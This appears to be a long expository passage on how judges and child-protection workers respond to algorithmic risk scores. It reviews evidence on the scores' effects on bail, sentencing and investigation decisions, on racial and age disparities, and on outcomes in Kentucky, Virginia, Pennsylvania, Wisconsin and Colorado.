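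Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being unable to pay money bail. The judge assigns a penalty of 1 to detaining him and 4 to being blamed for a visible mistake. Money bail then has an expected penalty of 0.5 (50% of 1) and lenient bail 0.8 (20% of 4), so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation halves the penalty for blame to 2, the expected penalty of lenient bail falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses it instead, while still estimating the risk of misconduct at 20%.

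Recommendations affected even judges who already knew the risk level, which is Albright's main evidence for the blame explanation. If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, they should have had no effect on these judges. She also cites anecdotes. Reporting from New York City, where the law had recently changed, described judges routinely saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment.

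Other explanations fit the Kentucky data just as well. Judges may have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked, regardless of who would be blamed. They may also have found it easier to accept the default than to give a reason for departing from it, even a two-word reason. Either would make lenient bail more common without changing anyone's view of the risk. The blame explanation also doesn't easily account for the fading of the effect, since judges could still have blamed the legislature's recommendation when they returned to their old habits. Perhaps the recommendation protected them less than they had hoped, but Albright's data end in 2013 and can't show whether that was the reason.

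Her results establish fairly well that a recommendation can change judges' decisions separately from the prediction behind it. This makes it risky to generalise from one court to another, because Kentucky's recommendation came from a statute, and a local committee's suggestion on a printout may carry less weight.

### Black and white defendants with the same risk level

Albright's 2019 slides cover 383,080 bail decisions for men between July 2009 and June 2013. They show that after the law, judges overrode the recommendation of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Black and white defendants at the same risk level would have received the same bail decision if every judge had followed the recommendation. Neither the risk levels nor the charges and criminal records that the judges heard about explained much of the gap.

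Differences between counties explained more of the racial gap. Judges in counties with mostly white defendants followed the recommendation more often than judges in counties with a larger share of Black defendants, which in Kentucky tend to be the bigger counties. This can create a statewide racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In an invented example, a rural county has 95 white and 5 Black defendants, and its judge starts granting lenient bail to 50% of each group instead of 30%. An urban county has 60 white and 40 Black defendants, and its judge goes from 30% to 35% for each group. Across the two counties, the rate of lenient bail rises from 30% to 44% for white defendants and from 30% to 37% for Black defendants.

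Stevenson similarly found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in who stayed in jail, once she accounted for trends that differed by region.

In her 2019 analysis, Albright found that differences between judges explained most of the new gap among low-risk defendants, but not the gap among moderate-risk ones. Individual judges appeared to treat moderate-risk Black and white defendants differently after the law, though they had not done so before. She suggested that judges have to guess at the details behind a crude label such as "moderate", and that some might use race to do so.

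In her later estimates, which give more weight to differences between judges, lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk increased by 17.5 percentage points if they were white and 9.4 points if they were Black. When she let the response to the law vary by judge, this racial gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment by individual judges than the 2019 analysis gave, but it does not rule out such treatment.

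It is unclear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggested that judges in large counties may pay less attention to new policies because they have more experience, or may have seen more released defendants get into trouble. Whatever the reason, a Black man in a large county was less likely to benefit from the recommendation than a white man with the same score in a small one. Even a race-neutral formula could not have prevented this while judges were free to ignore it.

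### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners, the judicial officers who hold the first hearing after an arrest, had the PSA scores in a random half of their hearings, along with a recommendation based on a local rule called the decision-making framework (DMF). The prosecutor and defence lawyer also had access to the scores in those hearings, so the results include any effect the scores had on their arguments. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

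The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything, and cash bail. With the PSA, decisions moved towards its recommendations. High scorers got cash bail more often and low scorers less often. The table shows the decisions for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime.

| Decision for defendants scoring 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
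|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The share of defendants given signature bonds fell by 13 percentage points, but nearly all of those affected got low cash bail instead. Many of them may have been able to pay it, which would help explain why defendants in the two halves of the experiment spent a similar number of days in jail before their cases ended.

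The other outcomes didn't change measurably either. A new crime followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it. Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates or racial fairness. They conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little stronger than the evidence allows. With the 1,891 cases in the interim data, a comparison like this would have a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. The full trial ran longer and would have a narrower margin, but it could still have missed a small benefit or harm.

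Only one official, or perhaps a few, made the decisions in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues write of a single judge in the interim data, while Griffin and colleagues refer to commissioners without saying how many. The trial is therefore good evidence of how the PSA affected those officials' decisions, but much weaker evidence about judges in general.

### Why the outcomes did not change

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect, and call both their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, the rates of missed court dates, new crime and violent crime rose only modestly with the score. This contrasts with the PSA's results in New Mexico.

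The bail decisions themselves could partly explain the flat pattern. Someone with a high score is more likely to get cash bail and may spend weeks in jail before paying it, which leaves less time to miss a hearing or commit a crime. That would make high scorers look safer than they are. Griffin and colleagues accept that the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

The other explanation is that bail made little difference to how people behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on their bail, for example by missing court or committing a crime after a signature bond but not after low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could not have done much good, because no decision open to the commissioner would have changed most people's behaviour. The estimate is less secure than the trial's main results, since the trial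 randomised the PSA and not bail.

By a rough calculation, the effect on defendants' behaviour would have been too small for a trial of this size to detect. In the interim data, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 5.6 more cases out of 100 when she had it. If 5.6% of bail decisions change, and 5% of the people affected behave differently as a result, that is about three people in every thousand. Part of this effect would also cancel out, because the PSA made some decisions stricter and others more lenient.

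### Would the score have done better without the judge?

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the interim data to compare the judge's decisions with those of a court in which the PSA recommendation decides every case. They found that the judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher than her decision. Giving the judge the PSA did not improve her accuracy, but following the recommendation every time would have reduced it and imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. A large language model tested in the judge's place also classified defendants less accurately than she did.

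The New York simulation, which seems to show the opposite, could hold the jailing rate fixed. In Dane County, the recommendation called for cash bail more often than the judge did. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless cash bail, even if it ranks people well. So part of the PSA's poor performance could come from the local threshold rather than the nine facts it uses. That would not settle whether the judge was wise to depart from the recommendation in particular cases.

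Whether risk scores make judges more lenient depends on what the rule-makers chose to recommend for each score. Kentucky's recommendation was more lenient than its judges had been, and they became more lenient. In Dane County, the recommendation for many high scorers was harsher than the judge's usual decision, and those defendants got more cash bail. In both places, judges moved part of the way towards the recommendation.

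Griffin and colleagues are running similar trials of the PSA in other jurisdictions and plan to check whether the same two explanations hold there.

### Courts that changed more than the score

Results elsewhere are mixed. A commentary in The Hill says that risk assessment contributed to a dramatic fall in the number of people held before trial in New Jersey, but that the detention rate in Lucas County, Ohio, rose after the court adopted a risk assessment. New Jersey introduced its score as part of a wider reform that almost eliminated money bail, so it is hard to credit the score with much of the fall. Judges who can no longer set bail that poor defendants cannot afford will detain fewer people that way, whether or not they see a score. Kentucky kept money bail, and judges there went back to using it.

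A risk score can improve bail decisions more where judges assess risk poorly than where they already release most low-risk people, provided the judges use it. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), based on a case study of more than 175,000 defendants in New York City, concludes that judges often assess risk inaccurately in ordinary bail decisions.

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a court adopted a risk score. After the court adopted the score, release without money bail rose and pretrial detention fell. The comparison is convincing only if nothing else changed at the same time, but the pattern makes sense because the gains seem to have gone mainly to poor defendants, who are the most likely to be jailed when judges set money bail.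 Violent offending before trial did not increase, but non-violent offending may have risen slightly.

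## What happened when scores were used at sentencing and parole?

A bail judge is supposed to consider mainly whether a defendant will flee or be arrested again. A sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment the defendant deserves, so she can accept a prediction of reoffending and still have good reasons not to act on it. More than half of US states use risk scores at sentencing in at least some cases, according to a list in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), and the courts have placed few limits on their use.

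The best evidence on the effects of these scores comes from Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges there changed their sentences in response to a score, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

### Virginia's worksheet for non-violent offenders

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to divert 25% of non-violent offenders from jail or prison, and its new sentencing commission built a risk-prediction model, the nonviolent risk assessment, to choose them. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper describes the model, which went statewide in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent conviction and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended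 jail or prison. It predicted whether they would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community.

After the conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet, adding up points for the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. If the total fell below a threshold, they ticked a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, the alternative was probation or a shorter jail sentence. For someone facing jail, it was probation or another punishment in the community. The judge could find the exact score in the pages behind the cover sheet, but it came with no probability of reoffending, and she was free to ignore the recommendation.

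Prosecutors used the worksheet as well as judges. They had the results while negotiating pleas, and nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas. When a prosecutor and a defence lawyer had already agreed on a sentence, officials were less likely to fill in the worksheet. Stevenson and Doleac write "judges" for brevity, but prosecutors effectively made some of the decisions they measured.

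### Sentences changed but the totals did not

To test whether the box affected sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the threshold with those just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and guideline sentences. Those just above the threshold, whose box was not ticked, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the later appendix, the difference was about 1.75 months on an average sentence of just under 11 months.

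Judges diverted 44% of the defendants with a tick and 16% of those without one. The tick can't explain most of that gap, because judges would have diverted many people with short records anyway. The 6-point jump at the threshold is a better measure of the tick's effect, but it applies only to borderline cases. For people with very high or very low scores, the researchers had to predict what scores defendants would have received before 2002. They estimated that the tool lengthened sentences by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and shortened them by about 7% for the least risky fifth.

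To estimate the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used about 65,000 felony cases from the two years before and the two years after it was introduced, and compared the change in incarceration among eligible defendants with the change among ineligible ones. Incarceration rose by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. That rules out a fall of more than about 0.7 points, although the programme was meant to keep people out of prison. Judges were more lenient with defendants whose box was ticked, but harsher sentences for the others apparently offset this. The tick was meant only to encourage leniency, but judges seem to have taken a missing tick into account too.

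There is no sign that the tool reduced crime, although the New York bail simulation suggests that locking up riskier people in place of safer ones would do so. Reconvictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1. When the researchers counted the three years from release instead, reconvictions rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points, while new felony charges showed no clear change. An increase in one measure among several is too little evidence to conclude that the tool increased crime.

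Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports much more favourable results for the same tool, from Yi-Jen Ho's study of more than 50,000 convictions. The recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's null result, because Ho's figures cover the people who got the recommendation but not those who may have received longer sentences because of it.

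When judges accepted the tool's recommendation for an alternative punishment, about 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with about 26% when judges jailed the person instead. Ho also concludes that following the tool's advice reduces reoffending, but judges chose whom to jail. If they picked the people who worried them most, the jailed group would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence, so the comparison can't show that the judges were wrong to override the tool.

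### Youth as a risk and as a reason for mercy

On Virginia's worksheet, being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous adult incarcerations. Young people are much more likely to reoffend, and almost every risk-prediction model in criminal justice relies heavily on age. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A 19-year-old is more impulsive and more easily led than a 40-year-old, arguably deserves less blame, and may well grow out of crime.

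Virginia's judges kept to the tradition of leniency toward young defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older people did. If judges won't jail many of the people with the highest predicted risk because they are young, a tool that identifies them cannot prevent much crime.

Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may therefore have overestimated how often judges make prediction mistakes. They expect judges to be just as reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings, where the law gives youth less weight. The criticism is fair for simulations that count every release of a high-risk defendant as an error, but it can't explain all the apparent mistakes. Some New York judges still failed a version of Rambachan's test that let them apply different standards to defendants of different ages.

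A judge who is given a risk label may also not notice the conflict. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) discusses an argument by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin about how algorithms weigh youth, and describes a hypothetical case in which a judge sentences a young woman whom an "evidence-based" system has labelled high risk. The judge may not realise that the label is largely due to the woman's age, and could punish her more heavily for her youth, which the judge would normally count in her favour.

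Something like this may have happened in Virginia on a small scale. After the state introduced the tool, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences grew by about 12%, both relative to older defendants. Judges were still lenient towards young defendants, but less so than before.

### How well the tool predicted

The judges' mercy is only part of the explanation, because the score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stevenson and Doleac think the AUC is lower than for other instruments partly because Virginia scored only people with similar, fairly minor offences, who are harder to rank by risk.

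Among offenders who were not jailed, those in the riskiest tenth were about 14 percentage points more likely to be reconvicted than those in the safest tenth. If the tool had moved three jail places in every hundred from the safest tenth to the riskiest, reconvictions would have fallen by roughly 0.4 of a percentage point (3% of 14), which is well within the study's margin of error. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit, and the lack of a measured reduction in crime is less surprising than it seems when compared with the New York simulation.

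A more sophisticated model would hardly have helped. Stevenson and Doleac trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on the worksheet's inputs and much additional information, including race. Its AUC was 0.591. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Pennsylvania's parole board uses a random forest on real cases. Such forecasts may suit parole better than sentencing, because a parole board has more reason to focus on future risk than a judge, who must also set the punishment. But evidence on parole is scarce. Stevenson and Doleac's survey of research on the real-world effects of prediction algorithms lists only one parole study, Richard Berk's 2017 evaluation of the Pennsylvania forecasts, and one board's experience is a narrow basis for conclusions about others.

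Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison might make high-risk people more likely to offend, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. Defendants just above the threshold, who were jailed more often and for longer, were instead 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. That estimate is suspiciously large, since only about 6 more defendants in every 100 went to jail, and the same comparison using convictions found no significant difference. Still, these results don't support the idea that prison cancelled the benefit.

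### What strict compliance would have done

To see how much judges' discretion mattered, Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened in Virginia if every defendant below the threshold had been diverted. The results depend on what "diverted" means for people who were facing prison, and on whether judges keep their discretion over people above the threshold. The table, drawn from the paper's appendix, shows changes in the incarceration rate in percentage points. Its first row gives the estimated real effects for comparison.

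| Rule | All eligible defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black relative to white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges actually did | +1 | +4 | −1 |
| Nobody below the threshold is jailed | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| Below the threshold, 12 months in jail replaces prison and nothing replaces jail | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| The same, and everyone above the threshold gets the average sentence for their score and guideline | +5 | +11 | −2 |
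| Nobody below the threshold is jailed, and everyone above it gets the average sentence | −7 | +16 | +1 |

The large 19-point fall is what the legislature might have hoped for. The fourth row shows an increase because an average of several sentences is almost never zero, so nearly everyone above the threshold goes to jail for some time, including people a real judge would not have jailed.

Under every version, young defendants do much worse relative to older ones than they did in practice. Judges' discretion therefore prevented most of the reduction in incarceration, but it also protected young people from most of the tool's effect on them. Which of these matters more is a question about punishment that the data can't settle. Strict compliance would probably not have reduced crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation implies slightly more reoffending, though this estimate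 is rough because it doesn't correct for selective labels.

### Race and poverty

The racial effects of strict compliance are small, and their direction depends on the definition. None of those in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level. Black defendants had clearly higher scores. At the same guideline sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk, mostly because of differences in past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. But judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the tool, so following it would not necessarily have widened the gap.

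Judges did not apply the tool evenly. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score and guideline sentence, even after accounting for differences between judges. Ho found that judges more often denied the recommended alternative to Black offenders, who went without probation 6% more often and served about a month longer than comparable white offenders.

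Neither finding shows that the tool made racial disparities worse than before. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that it did, although their data were also consistent with an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the working paper, they separately analysed the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the threshold. Among those judges, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. They call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who follow a score closely may differ from others in many ways.

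A risk score may also change how a defendant's poverty affects the sentence. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge read one of four versions, assigned at random, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk information. The risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one.

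The researchers suggest that a judge may see poverty as a partial excuse when she is thinking about blame, but as a warning when she is thinking about future crime. Risk information could shift her attention from blame to future crime. The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the information changed these judges' answers, but they were sentencing a fictional defendant in a single case, with no lawyers and no consequences.

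Real cases in Virginia suggest that judges can still show poor defendants some leniency when they have a risk score. Unemployed defendants got sentences about 7% shorter than employed defendants with the same score. But unemployment had already added points to their scores, so judges may only have been offsetting some of that increase.

### The sex-offence tool that shortened sentences

Virginia introduced a second instrument in July 2001, for people convicted of rape or sexual assault. Unlike the first, it was designed to allow longer sentences for people judged more likely to reoffend. The commission built it from the records of 579 offenders to predict rearrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person within five years of release. A score above one of three thresholds raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score led to a recommendation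 for a shorter sentence. If the top of the range had been ten years, for example, the judge could now give up to 15, 20 or 40 years and still comply with the guidelines.

Judges used the extra room to give longer sentences, about 34% longer for defendants just above the lowest threshold than for those just below it. Yet after the tool was introduced, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24% compared with other crimes, and the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by 5 percentage points, from 96%. Greater leniency towards low scorers must have outweighed the longer sentences for high scorers.

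Stevenson and Doleac think the score gave judges political cover. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender whose case featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. A judge who gives a rapist a light sentence risks a public outcry, especially if the rapist offends again. In California, voters removed Judge Aaron Persky after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault. A low score lets a judge point to a second opinion. Albright gives a similar explanation for why Kentucky's judges became more lenient. In Virginia, however, nobody had recommended leniency, so the cover came from the absence of a warning.

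Several Virginia judges told the researchers something similar, but the study did not test this. The main alternative explanation is that judges learned that most sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this hard to believe, because the score only ranked offenders and gave no probabilities. But a judge who had been treating every rapist as a likely repeat offender could learn something from an empty box, even without a probability.

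The fall in sentences is better established than the reason for it. Sentences began to fall right after the tool arrived, and the state made no other relevant change to rape sentencing at the time. But the evidence comes from roughly 250 rape convictions a year, and the appendix to the published article reports results only for the non-violent tool. The researchers did not measure reoffending, because most of these people were still in prison.

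### Judges who stopped looking

As in Kentucky, the effect of Virginia's non-violent tool faded. The jump in sentences at the threshold was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. The effect of the early training may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and found that it added little to what they already knew.

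Garrett, Monahan and a colleague surveyed judges across Virginia about the state's risk-assessment tool. Only half said they always or almost always considered the results, and 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience. One judge paid the worksheets little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Most judges had no objection in principle to considering the risk of reoffending. But most also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and a recommendation for treatment or supervision is of little use where neither is available. Some, having received almost no training in the tool, did not fully understand that it was there for them to use.

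Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the state's risk-assessment tool. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 of them, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected a decision.

Lawmakers ordered the tool in 2010. From 2017 to 2019 the commission received more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile and many warning of racial bias. In response, it removed the most controversial features one at a time. The version that courts began using in July 2020 still calculates a score from 0 to 18, but the judge never sees it. If the defendant's risk is low or high, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", and if the risk is in between, it reads "NA". "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a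 pre-sentence report, which might help the judge identify someone suitable for an alternative sentence.

A judge who reads the box therefore can't tell whether the model has rated the defendant safe or dangerous. The judges also didn't want advice about when to order reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might have to spend that time in jail.

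Many judges barely knew the tool existed. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, refusing to believe that the county used it, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission's training campaign had coincided with the start of the pandemic. More training might not have helped much, since another judge talked to Pruss while attending a compulsory-education session on a computer in the background.

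Some judges disliked the idea of scoring defendants, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But a narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a case, and many wanted more data than they were getting, such as data on how different sentences affect reoffending. In counties whose pre-sentence reports already included a more detailed instrument from Ohio, supporters of risk assessment preferred that instrument to the state's new tool. Pruss concludes that the judges were indifferent to the new tool more because of how the state had designed and introduced it than because they distrusted algorithms in general.

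Pruss invited 86 judges, and only 17% took part. The volunteers probably knew more about risk assessment than their colleagues, so the true level of use may be even lower. Pruss discloses having campaigned against such technology, which could have influenced the questions or the interpretation of the answers. But the commission's figures also support the central finding, because they show that judges did not change how they ordered pre-sentence reports after the tool arrived.

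## How do child-protection workers use a risk score?

Most of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed hardly looked at their state's tool, but child-protection workers in one Colorado county recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one. These workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often, however. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which children had fewer hospital visits linked to abuse and neglect when workers had a score. If that is right, a score can help workers make better choices even when they don't simply follow it. But the result is statistically fragile, and scores have changed decisions differently in other places.

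### A choice made in minutes

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and investigate roughly half of them. Staff usually have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate, using what the caller said and whatever they can find in the family's records. Wrongly leaving a report alone may keep a child in danger, while a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive and often stigmatising visit and takes investigators' time away from other children. Grimon and Mills calculate from California data that most children confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

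State law also limits workers' choice. The Colorado workers' training included the example of a caller who clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no record. The county must investigate that report, even though a score based on the family's history would probably be low. It should not investigate a child with a long record, whose score would probably be high, if the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Workers therefore could not lawfully follow scores alone.

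### Allegheny's score and its defaults

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. In Allegheny County, screeners decide whether to investigate the other 85% or so of reports, which mainly concern neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how they made that decision before August 2016. They could look up everyone in the household in the county's linked databases, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and managers could not tell whether they had looked. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes.

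The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) turns those records into a score for each child, and the screener sees the highest score in the household. The first version predicted whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again. Later versions predict only removal. According to a 2024 research summary from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, this is because a high score for a repeat report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbour or teacher who watches a family closely might report it repeatedly.

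Removal is a more serious event, but it is also a decision by officials. If they have been too quick to remove certain children, a model trained on those removals will give similar children high scores. It is reassuring that a similar model in Colorado also predicted hospital visits linked to maltreatment, although its developers had no hospital records to train it on.

Allegheny's default is to investigate families with high scores and not to investigate those with low scores, but the high-score default is stronger. A screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to leave a high-scoring family alone, and can investigate a low-scoring family without approval. For its first two years, the tool had only the high-score default. The county added the low-score default in November 2018, and at first it covered just 4% of reports.

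### The Colorado trial

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where 92% of residents are white. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. One member looked up records while another typed notes, and the team had to agree on a decision. About 170 workers took part, far more than in the Dane County bail experiment, which involved one judge or a handful of commissioners.

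The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, and did not use the new allegation. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 past child reports from across the state. Its AUC was 0.76, slightly better than the 0.72 reported for Allegheny. A score of 1 meant less than a 0.5% chance of removal within two years, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen displayed these percentages, but workers seem to have discussed only the 1 to 20 score.

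From November 2020 to March 2022, the county randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when someone first reported it. After hearing the caller's account, the team opened the tool. For half of the families, it showed a score for each child, with the highest most prominent. For the rest it showed nothing, and the team wrote "No Score" in its notes. Managers encouraged workers to consult the tool but did not require it, and the score came without a recommendation.

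Teams investigated about 30% of reports in both groups. Grimon and Mills then linked the 4,681 children to hospital records from the whole state.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.11 |
| Any injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.34 |
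| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.06 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard alone, but all six are in the same direction. Grimon and Mills therefore combined them into one harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). A standard deviation measures how widely children differ, and the average change was small, at a twentieth of one.

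Much of the benefit was at the worst end of the index. The share of children in the worst 1% fell by about 60%, or roughly 20 children. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. The researchers' lowest estimate of what maltreatment costs the public is $62,500 per child, so preventing five cases would pay for the first two years.

Two checks make it more likely that the score was responsible. The tool was temporarily down for 11% of the children who should have had a score, and their outcomes resembled those of the group without scores. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so families don't seem to have simply stopped taking children to hospital.

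### The same number of investigations, but different children

Investigators can reduce injuries without doing more investigations if they visit different families. In an invented example, 10 of 100 reported children, each from a different family, will be injured if nobody steps in, and investigating a child's family prevents the injury half the time. A team that picks 30 families at random will reach three of the ten children on average, leaving 8.5 injuries. If the team picks its 30 families more carefully and reaches six of the ten, an average of seven injuries will remain.

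Grimon and Mills have two main pieces of evidence that this happened. When investigators visited families that teams had chosen using a score, they found injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% for families chosen without one. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. The two groups started with similar risks and these children got no investigation at that point, so the most likely explanation is that teams with a score were better at recognising who was safe. The first result is fairly strong, while the second falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

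Teams made better choices without investigating more high-scoring children, which is odd because a high score did predict harm. One reason is that the new allegation often legally determines whether the agency investigates, whatever the family's history. Another is that the agency already knew many of these families. It had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

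Grimon and Mills think the score helped mainly by saving effort. Teams no longer had to piece together years of records on several children and adults, so they could concentrate on what the caller had said and how it fitted the family's past. In the researchers' mathematical model, a worker forms an impression m of a child's danger, which equals the true risk r plus a random error. Since she knows that her impressions are unreliable, she estimates the risk as

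(1 − γ)α + γm

where α is the average risk among reported children and γ is the share of the variation in impressions that reflects real differences between children.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average risk is 5, and that a child's true risk and the worker's impression of it are both 13. If γ is a quarter, she leans heavily on the average and estimates only 7, so she may leave the family alone. If a clear summary of the family's history removes enough error to raise γ to a half, her estimate rises to 9. Children in unusual danger then stand out more clearly, as do unusually safe children. This can happen even if the score isn't high, as long as it helps the worker make sense of the other information.

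The teams' notes give this account modest support. Teams that saw a score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". But the researchers chose these words because they expected the tool to draw attention to them. The words about time also refer to both the past and the present, so their increased use doesn't show that attention moved to the current allegation. A program that used the topics in the notes to predict whether a team had seen a score did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55.

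Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases: those with uncertainty expressed in the notes, those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those where the child had recently been to hospital. The score may have freed up attention for these cases. But the reduction could also have been concentrated there because these children had the most harm to prevent, since in the group without scores they suffered more than other children. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number, whatever its value, prompted teams to think harder about the family's history.

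### How firm is the Colorado result?

Researchers who measure many outcomes can find a significant one by chance, so it matters which outcomes they committed to in advance. In August 2020, before their trial began, Grimon and Mills listed injuries and emergency visits among the outcomes in their entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register of economics trials. They added details about the hospital outcomes in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before they received the hospital records. The entry includes all six parts of the harm index.

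The researchers registered the six measures in advance but not the index that combines them, so the most important p-value depends on a choice they made later. They tried several other ways of combining the measures, and the weakest result was a 13% reduction with a p-value of 0.10. New reports and removals to foster care, which they had also registered, did not change significantly, but the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals.

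Drafts of the paper also give different figures for injuries. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in one abstract, but the results for all 4,681 children show a 21% fall. The larger figure appears to come from the 3,431 children whose first report came in the trial's first year. Focusing on them is sensible because the hospital records cover a longer period after their reports, and teams could see everyone's scores once the trial ended. But the researchers had not registered that restriction. The 21% figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

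Grimon and Mills's account of how workers used the score has changed more. They originally emphasised that teams with the tool became less likely to investigate high-scoring families. They later traced this result to 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool. The pattern disappeared when they excluded those children.

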